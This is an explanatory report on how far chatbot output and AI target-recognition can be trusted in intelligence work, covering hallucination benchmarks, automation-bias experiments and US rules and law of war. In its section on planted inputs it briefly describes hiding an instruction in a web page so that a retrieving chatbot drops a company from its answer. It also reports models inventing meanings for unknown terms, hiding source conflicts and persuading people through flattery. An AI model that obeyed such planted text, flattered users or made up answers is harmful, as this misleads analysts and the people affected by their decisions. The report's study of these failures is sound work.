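An intelligence chatbot usually works from documents it is given, so recall tests cover only part of what it does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions. A chatbot can summarize a forged manifest faithfully and still give a false account of the cargo.

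Language models can misread even a very short text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. Models process text in tokens such as "EEP", which obscures individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. Manifests contain many codes in which one character changes the meaning, so an office would do well to read them with a reasoning model or an ordinary exact search.

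*HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, found that factual errors outnumbered faithfulness errors in every model tested. This is mildly encouraging for tools that work from documents. But the questions were chosen because they tend to provoke errors, and a good result on them is weak evidence of how a model would handle a long file of intercepts.

Some newer tests grade whole documents strictly. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, judges check each piece of work against its source documents and give it no credit if they find a single material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. A similar standard would suit intelligence reports, where one false sentence about cargo can trigger an operation.

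Language models also have difficulty with sources that contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that a quarter of open-domain questions retrieve contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous. It also cites earlier work in which leading models often ignored such conflicts and gave overconfident answers. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) tested several strong models on questions built from fact-checking data. The models did not consistently report conflicts even when the prompt told them to look for them, and they did especially badly when some of the answers conflicted and others did not. A file on a ship usually has that mixture, since the manifest, the port records and an intercept may agree on the route but disagree on the cargo.

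A model that does not mention a conflict may still be able to detect it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models with two incompatible instructions. When asked directly whether the two were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72 percent of responses. When given an ordinary task, they acknowledged it in only 22 percent, mentioned some tension in another 36 percent and did not mention the problem in 42 percent. The percentages may differ for conflicting documents, but an analyst who wants to know whether sources disagree should probably ask that as a separate question.

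### Confidence and leading questions

A model's confidence carries some information, but the model may answer even when its confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured this in 1,000 trials of Gemma 27B, a medium-sized model from Google. Without instructions about a threshold, the model answered until its confidence fell to about 39 percent. If the confidence figure is accurate, an answer at that level is more likely to be wrong than right. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model responded to it but gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

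A reader of the finished report sees none of these numbers and has to rely on words such as "likely". Asking the model the same question twice can reveal more. In the SimpleQA experiment, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also had each model answer twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they disagreed. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 percent to 14 percent, while its right answers fell from 49 percent to 42 percent. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28 percent to 9 percent and right answers from 71 percent to 61 percent. For an analyst who fears false reports, the reduction in wrong answers is worth the loss of some right ones. But comparing answers won't expose a forged manifest, because both runs will report the same false cargo.

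Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, makes confidence even harder to judge. Tests that put a false assumption into the question measure part of it. HalluScore found that every model made errors on such questions and on questions about easily confused things. Across all question types, Claude Sonnet made factual errors in about 36 percent of answers and OpenAI's o3 in more than 80 percent. The questions were of kinds that tend to mislead, so everyday use would produce fewer errors. They were also in Arabic, which is relevant because many intercepts about a ship bound for the Middle East will not be in English.

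*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and names that do not exist. When researchers asked what such a term meant, the models invented an answer 33.4 percent of the time. When they asked whether it existed, the rate was 16.2 percent. Rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3, and none of the models named is a current frontier model. Because the wording affects the rate, an analyst with an unexplained code should ask whether any document defines it before asking what it is.

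Larger models make this mistake too. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stood for, initials used by the Production Guild of Great Britain. The chatbots offered a statistical method, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme, all wrong, and none asked for more context. A model could guess wrongly in the same way about an unfamiliar abbreviation on a manifest.

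In all of these tests, the pressure on the model comes from a single question. A user who repeats his suspicion over a long conversation, or rejects an innocent explanation, may exert more pressure.

### Ships, vehicles and military documents

Few published tests use military or intelligence material. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes possible uses but does not measure error rates. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, had a model write analysis reports on simulated warfare for a Chinese electronics group. Breaking the task into steps and having the model check its own work raised the reports' quality scores. Those scores do not show how often a model misidentifies something, because a clear and well-organised report can still name the wrong cargo.

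Training a model on specialist material may not solve the problem. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3-4B, fell from 16.7 percent to 8.5 percent after researchers trained it on a body of facts. The two figures come from different numbers of questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. When trained to abstain, the same model declined about 64 percent of the questions it should have declined, and only 57 percent of its refusals were justified. A much larger model might do better, but a unit that trains a chatbot on secret files should test the chatbot before trusting it.

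More tests exist for images. *SARChat-Bench-2M* (2025) covers radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. Of the 16 models it compared, several put images into the right category more than 96 percent of the time. When they had to find an object from a written description, their accuracy was below 75 percent for one target and below 40 percent for several. Picking out one suspect freighter in a crowded port resembles the harder task. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably do better.

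High scores can also reflect an easy test. The data in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) includes radar images of tanks, trucks and a bulldozer, 3,112 for training and 2,778 for testing. For each type, both sets show the same individual vehicle. The only T-72 tank, for example, has serial number A64, and the radar imaged it at 17 degrees for training and 15 degrees for testing. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise a familiar vehicle from almost the same angle, but not that it can recognise a different T-72 under a net, or one with fuel drums on the back.

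General-purpose chatbots without special training did poorly in an early trial. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between about 55 and 65 percent on one dataset. All three models are obsolete, so the scores are useful mainly as a baseline.

### False and planted inputs

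Ordinary benchmarks are designed on the assumption that nobody has falsified the source material. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio from equipment on board, which the crew can switch off or set to transmit another ship's identity or a false position. An outsider can also broadcast signals for a ship that is not there.

A smuggler and an honest trader will both write "machine parts" on a manifest, so the entry hardly changes the odds that the cargo is innocent. A chatbot that repeats the entry has read the document correctly and would get full marks on a test of faithfulness, so better reading skills do not solve this problem. An analyst needs evidence the smuggler does not control, such as a satellite image of the loading or the port's crane records.

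Someone may also try to make an innocent ship look guilty by forging a manifest, or by publishing a false story about the owner and letting other websites copy it. Retrieval might then return five passages that all go back to one author, and a model could describe them as several sources that agree. A false story that circulates long enough can also enter the training data of later models, and Kalai and colleagues point out that models reproduce errors from their training text.

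An adversary can hide an instruction in a web page, for example to leave a certain company out of an answer. A chatbot that retrieves the page may follow the instruction, because the model receives its own instructions and the retrieved documents as one stream of text. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but an adversary can keep trying new wordings.

Analysts often uncover deception by finding contradictions, such as a broadcast position that does not match a satellite image, or a ship that sits low in the water when its crew has reported an empty hold. Ordinary software does part of this work well, since it can search thousands of ship tracks for impossible speeds. A chatbot is riskier because language models often omit contradictions between their sources from their answers.

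### Why a benchmark rate does not carry over

The error rate in ordinary office use should be well below the benchmark rate, so a score of 22 percent wrong does not mean that a fifth of AI-written intelligence reports are false. Test designers choose hard questions, and Jackson and colleagues filtered theirs against leading models to keep them difficult. Their test also gives the model no documents, and retrieval usually helps. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of reliable and unreliable models hold for other questions.

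Other differences raise the error rate. Secret material is mostly absent from the training data, and a model errs more on questions unlike those it trained on. Intelligence is also sparse. A claim about a shipment may rest on a single intercept, whereas benchmark designers choose facts that authoritative publications have settled. Every question in such a benchmark has an answer, but the truthful reply to "what weapons parts is this ship carrying?" is almost always "none". Recall tests do not measure how often a model reports weapons parts when there are none, which is the important figure for that question.

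The length of a report also affects how likely it is to contain an error. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a report with 30 claims has a 74 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 30) of being entirely correct, so about one report in four contains at least one error. Most of these errors would be trivial, but a test of single short answers would still understate how often reports contain errors. HalluScore found a related pattern in which models that gave longer answers, such as Claude Opus, tended to make more partial errors than models that answered in a few words.

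The rate also depends on the whole system, including the retrieval program, the prompt and the version of the model. Classified networks may run an older version than the one at the top of a public ranking. An intelligence service could get a more relevant figure by testing the chatbot on past cases in which inspectors opened the containers. It could give the chatbot the manifests and intercepts without the outcome, then count how often it names the right cargo, names the wrong one or declines to answer. The sample would have to include many ordinary ships on which inspectors found nothing, because a model that always raises the alarm would score well on famous seizures alone.

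## Experiments on people who work from AI advice

A test on past cases can measure how often a chatbot gives an analyst a false answer, but not how often the analyst passes that answer on or whether a commander acts on it. Psychologists study the human part of this problem by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. This research began in the 1990s with pilots and cockpit computers.

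Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistakes. People may act on a wrong prompt, which psychologists call an error of commission. The analyst who circulated the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship made this kind of error. People may also miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is an error of omission. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated records risked making an error of omission.

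### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both errors on 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

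Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught every error by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

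These students overestimated how often the aid failed but still didn't check it. On average they guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid nevertheless improved their overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. They got 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. The aid was worth having if all mistakes are equally serious, but if a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one, the students would have done better without it. Striking a school is far worse than missing a barracks, so a tool can raise a headquarters' average accuracy and still do net harm.

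Airline pilots made the same kind of error as students, who had less reason to care about a gauge. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely showed an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify doing so.

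Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in simulated flights also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An officer who tells an inquiry that he checked a target may therefore be honestly mistaken, so a log of what he opened is better evidence than his memory.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. Participants learned which features to look for and had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features covered.

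After answering, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and was right or wrong at random. Participants were told that the adviser had either completed extensive testing or was still undergoing it. A control condition without advice brought the total to nine conditions.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people come closest to the right level of trust.

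The curve is weak evidence for this because changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who seldom changes answers may be rejecting good advice along with bad. The accuracy figures support the conclusion for one group, people who had done poorly during practice. The share of their changes that were correct rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. But few participants were at the experienced end of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

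Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public can stand in for the fairly junior personnel who would do this task, because they see no reason to expect the two groups to differ. However, participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing loses little by taking advice, whereas a trained analyst who recognises the aircraft has a reason to keep their own answer. Experiments on lay participants can therefore show which features of a tool make people rely on it more or less, but not how often a trained analyst would accept a wrong label.

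### Officers and other trained people

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier survey, tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* They gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. During practice, the cadets got 77 percent right and the civilians 52 percent. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 percent.

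In some of those rounds, the participant's first answer seems to have been wrong, so there was no correct answer to give up. If first answers were correct about as often as during practice, the cadets gave up a correct answer roughly one time in ten, and the civilians one time in three.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its cadets, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar.

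Both groups in the comparison were young, so it does not test the complaint by CNN's sources that young analysts trust AI too readily. But the civilians aged 25 or under changed their answers exactly as often as the full survey sample, whose average age was 46, so youth seems to have made little difference, on this task at least.

Evidence of automation bias in other professions is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who gain by finishing quickly and had no stake in the tasks. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on work similar to their own.

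In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, their first estimate was on the right side of a set threshold but wrong advice led them to overturn it. In 29, they corrected a wrong judgement after good advice. Expertise in the task therefore probably helps, but the engine shutdowns show that experienced people can still fail badly when a familiar system gives the alarm.

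No published experiment appears to have tested working intelligence analysts on false reports from a language model. The cadets are the closest substitute, but they could see the wings and tails they were judging, while an analyst reading about a closed container has nothing comparable to look at.

### When people and AI do worse together

These experiments leave open whether the person or the machine would have done better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

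g = (average score of the combination − average score it is compared with) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

People working with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by a small but statistically significant 0.23.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks.

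| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one also could not tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Soldiers recognised tanks better than Maven did in the 2024 figures, so if the same pattern holds, a soldier with Maven's advice should have done better than either alone. Once the software becomes more accurate than the soldiers, their corrections could start to lower its accuracy.

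In most of the experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options. On these decision tasks, people and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. On creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they scored 0.19 above. That gain could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think AI helps with creative work because much of it is routine filling-in.

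An intelligence report includes yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a ship is carrying a particular cargo, and people working with AI have a worse record on such judgements. A chatbot may well still improve the headings and the summary of the ship's route, and a reader who judges the whole document may find it better than the analyst's own draft.

The averages are a poor guide to any single tool because results varied widely between experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's chatbots. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but they are too few to support a conclusion.

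### What fluent answers do to doubt

An analyst who cannot tell what a crate contains should report that the contents are unknown. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes such answers rarer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always allowed them to decline to answer. They chose the questions and the model so that the AI was almost always wrong.

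In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. In an experiment that also measured confidence, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent.

Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked the AI less often and got more answers right. But even with a reminder of the stakes before every question, those with AI access declined to answer only 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those without it. The effect persisted when the advice appeared on the screen automatically. Marcoccia and colleagues designed the advice to fail, so the accuracy figures do not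 describe ordinary chatbot use, and losing ten cents is not comparable to risking a human life. The drop in "I don't know" answers is still a serious concern for cargo reports, where that is often the correct answer.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions in physics, probability and logic, then discuss some of them for up to five minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. The chats persuaded people substantially more often than a message that only stated the answer. In one experiment, people followed chatbots 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. Correct advice was more persuasive than incorrect advice only when people had been very confident in their first answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people. An analyst's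 chatbot is not instructed to deceive, but it may argue for a mistaken reading just as fluently.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although some may have checked because they were already suspicious. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports the same pattern in a large American sample, in which even invented links increased trust. Both experiments measured trust, so they don't show how many errors a reader with citations would catch. But they suggest that references in a report could make readers less inclined to open the sources.

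The evidence on explanations is less clear. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor a stated confidence level significantly changed joint performance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A reader can easily check a manifest line displayed beside the claim it supports, but would need to know metallurgy to easily check a paragraph on why a certain alloy suits centrifuges.

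Labelling the adviser as tested affected the cadets more than the civilians. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed that the adviser had been extensively tested. This was sensible, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was wrong as often as the other one. In a real headquarters, such a label would help only if someone had tested the tool on the kind of question the officer is asking.

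### Why people also reject good advice

People sometimes ignore a machine that is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. With the hotel reviews, for example, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and people with its advice were right 69 percent of the time, so they must have overruled it wrongly more often than they corrected it.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent. For civilians, the figures were 45.1 and 9.0 percent. Taken at face value, these results would mean that distrust is a much larger problem than over-reliance.

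But the count appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues write that they used only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, or about 519 rounds, which is close to the published total of 516. Cadets who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed were therefore probably counted as rejecting advice. Without separate figures for disagreements, nobody can tell how often the cadets were too stubborn.

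They also cite the Vincennes as a case of rejection, but they wrongly say that the Aegis system had identified the airliner as civilian. In fact, the crew disregarded the system's reading of the airliner's altitude.

People are most likely to reject AI advice when they are sure of their own skill or have seen the tool fail. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong. *Trusting the Tool* names false alarms as a common reason people stop using an automated aid. People tend to over-rely on a tool when they are unsure and it has been right for a long time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

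So the same office could ignore a ship-tracking program that raises many false alarms and trust a chatbot that has written fifty sound summaries. Scepticism about AI also protects only people who know they are dealing with it, and the officers who planned to intercept the Chinese ship did not know they were.

### What a human in the loop needs

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve a machine's output before anything happens. The arrangement prevents errors only if that person catches more of them than he introduces. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers but overturns a share r of its right ones. Review then raises accuracy only if

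(1 − a) × c > a × r.

If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a reviewer overturns 5 percent of its right answers, the reviewer must catch more than 45 percent of its wrong answers to improve overall accuracy. The students in Skitka's experiment resisted only about 35 percent of the wrong instructions. Before a strike, a lower catch rate could still be worthwhile, because approving a false target usually does more harm than dropping a real one. An official who says only that a person reviews every target leaves out the share of false targets that person catches.

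Feedback has the clearest experimental support. When Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of good advice later persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one with a record of bad advice. Without the answers, people could not tell the two apart, and the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the helpful one 38 percent. Intelligence analysts seldom learn the truth so quickly, because most reports lead to no search.

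Independent information helps only if people use it, and Skitka's students mostly followed the computer even with perfect gauges in front of them. According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. People answered first in both the aircraft and the tissue experiments, which may partly explain why they followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students did. Answering first does not protect people completely, since those in the chatbot conversations had also done so. An analyst who opens a file by asking the chatbot what the ship carries has no earlier answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

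Experiments give only limited support for giving reviewers more time. Under time pressure, the medical experts overturned correct judgements about 7 percent of the time, no more often than without it, but their errors were larger. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined shorter time limits with better-hidden aircraft. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people followed an AI's wrong advice whether or not they were under time pressure. Reviewers do need some minimum time, because nobody can compare a target with a new photograph in 20 seconds. Beyond that, extra minutes seem to help little unless the reviewer has something specific to check.

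None of these experiments tests how having the authority to refuse AI advice affects decisions. Every participant could reject the advice without angering a superior or delaying an operation, so the results may understate how often a junior officer would follow it. The Patriot crews, whom the Army had trained to trust the software, were in a much weaker position to refuse. The closest evidence comes from Mosier and colleagues, who found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

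Skitka tested several common remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Errors did not fall significantly when students had a second crew member, were ordered to verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" on the screen. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, so a reviewer with no other duties might do better. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, which is still 43 percent. None of the remedies significantly reduced the number of events students missed when the computer gave no warning.

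## What the rules and the law require before force is used

Most written rules on identification are orders to verify. In Skitka's study, an order to verify every instruction did not significantly reduce students' errors. Some of these rules would probably have stopped the false cargo report or the strike on the Minab school if analysts and commanders had followed them. The Pentagon's best-known rule on AI in weapons would not have helped in either case, because it does not cover software that only informs people.

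### Sourcing rules for intelligence reports

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for written analysis in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to use all relevant information, identify their sources and describe how good those sources are. Analysts must also separate what a source reports from what they infer, consider other explanations and express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent.

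Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The same requirement applies to confidence levels and alternative hypotheses.

Under these rules, the claim that the Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components needed an endnote citing the manifest, an intercept or another document. That requirement would have exposed an invented claim more easily than a misread document. It is not publicly known whether the report had endnotes.

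The two directives may not have applied in full. They govern finished analysis, while a formatted message that only passes on raw information follows other rules. CNN's term "standard intelligence report" could refer to either. The report also came from a military headquarters rather than an intelligence agency, although military analysts generally train to the same standards.

Neither directive appears to have changed in 2026. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the latest approval of Directive 203 to June 2023. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a supplement to Directive 206 on open-source and commercial information. According to a blog post, *ICS 206–01*, the supplement explains how to cite AI-generated reports, but a blog post is weak evidence of what an official standard requires. Even if the post is right, a rule about open sources might not cover an answer that also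 drew on secret intercepts.

The rule that best fitted the ship case was in a framework issued with National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security, which President Biden signed in October 2024. The framework prohibited circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that made this clear to readers. An analyst who had rewritten a sentence could claim that the analysis was not based "solely" on AI output. But asking a chatbot for a finding, and then asking AI to write the report, comes very close to what the framework prohibited. President Trump did not rescind the memorandum until 5 June 2026, so the prohibition was probably still in force when the report went out.

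The Pentagon's rule for AI-generated code is stricter than any it has published for AI-written intelligence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and review it about as rigorously as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and each project must keep a record of the models and versions it used. An officer planning a boarding would benefit from the same information, but CNN's sources said the government has no single standard for verifying what its AI tools produce.

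### How targeting doctrine treats an old record

The main US document on strikes is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual. Joseph Orenstein, a retired Army lawyer who wrote the Just Security analysis of the Minab strike, reads it as requiring current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so that staff may not simply accept a label they find in a database. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies the label, but Central Command's targeting officers, lawyers and commanders share the responsibility for checking it.

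This is more demanding than validation, in which a board mainly checks whether a target fits the commander's objectives and the rules. If Orenstein is right, staff broke the doctrine before the school site reached a board. He points out that legal reviewers who started from the old label would not have found the error either.

The doctrine is a limited safeguard. Joint publications are authoritative, but they let a commander depart from them in exceptional circumstances, and a commander on the first day of a war can easily think the exception applies. Orenstein also cites no maximum age for a record. Without a limit, staff can disagree about whether a two-year-old image is current, although hardly anyone would call a 2013 image current.

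For the ship, a review of all sources would have meant comparing the chatbot's claim with the manifest and the intercepts. Officials apparently made a similar comparison just before the boarding. It is unclear whether they used the targeting process at all, because doctrine for strikes is poorly suited to a search.

### Why the weapons directive does not reach a chatbot

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which governs autonomy in weapons, requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing before the military fields the weapons.

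The directive sorts weapons by how much an operator controls. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists the levels as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person selects, while an autonomous one can select and engage targets by itself once someone switches it on.

A chatbot that tells an analyst what a ship carries fits none of these categories, and the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Whether it covers a target-recognition program depends on whether the program is part of a weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use software to identify targets or point them out to an operator, so it would cover a classifier built into a missile battery such as Patriot. Maven can do similar work, but it is a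 separate program and apparently falls outside the directive, even if its label leads to a missile strike on a building.

Drawing a line somewhere is sensible, because almost any software can inform a decision to use force, including a weather forecast or a spreadsheet of fuel stocks, and the Pentagon could not put all of it through combat testing. But a program that identifies buildings is much more closely connected to the attack than a weather forecast is, and a directive could cover that function without covering everything else.

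Extending the directive would not by itself have saved the school, because officers selected the site and approved the strike, and the Tomahawks apparently went where people had sent them. A strike on a school can therefore satisfy a rule about human judgement if the people exercising it rely on a false record. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, Arms Control Association, 2026) adds that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition.

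Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June, or by 3 September, but no new version appears to have come out by late November. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this obscure document became central to an argument about bombing with AI. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (Gallego, 2026) asked how the directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The 2023 version does not adequately address this risk because it regulates weapons rather than targeting recommendations.

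### The duty to verify a target

The law of war is broader because it applies to attacks regardless of the tools used. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Orenstein treats the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

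The protocol and the United States differ mainly in how they treat mistakes. As Orenstein explains the protocol's rule of distinction, the target must actually be a military objective. The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is one, reasoning that commanders can act only on the information they have. Whether a strike based on an old database entry meets the US standard then depends largely on whether it was reasonable to believe the entry.

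Orenstein concludes that the failure to check the target was very hard to justify. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, but the target was a fixed site that the United States could photograph freely, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become a school. He regards the failure to check as a violation in itself, separate from that of hitting a civilian building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise concludes that using outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

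The United States chose the date of the attack, and the building was a low-priority target that could have waited. The government would therefore have a poor defence if it argued that analysts had thousands of records to update and that Iran might have struck first.

Orenstein wrote in March that commanders were unlikely to bear criminal responsibility for the strike unless someone had specifically warned them that the site was misclassified. CNN's July report strengthens part of his case. Its sources described warnings that commanders had bypassed, but these were only about the age of the data. A commander who ignores such a warning is less able to claim that his belief about the target was reasonable, but he still may not know that he is bombing a school.

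A war crime generally requires intent. Senior officials have said that the United States would not "deliberately target" a school, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, examines what that description means legally. According to Orenstein, a genuine mistake rules out the most direct route to a war-crimes charge but does not excuse a failure to verify. He considers dereliction of duty under US military law the more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular service member had a duty to check the record, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it. That person may be hard to identify when several offices each assume that another is checking.

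Software can make the US standard easier to meet. An officer who believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence may have approved a target in good faith. Whether his belief was reasonable depends on his training and what the program displayed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI mistook the school for a military site is too narrow, because AI systems also change the conditions in which people make legal judgements. That concern is well founded here, although Maven's role remains uncertain. If courts and inquiries accept trust in a program as good faith, armies will have less reason to find out what their programs check.

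States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. US military rules impose the same duty, and the Minab inquiry presumably meets part of it. The UN human rights chief and several UN experts called for an independent investigation. An unpublished report by the armed forces responsible does little to meet that demand.

### When a navy may board a foreign ship

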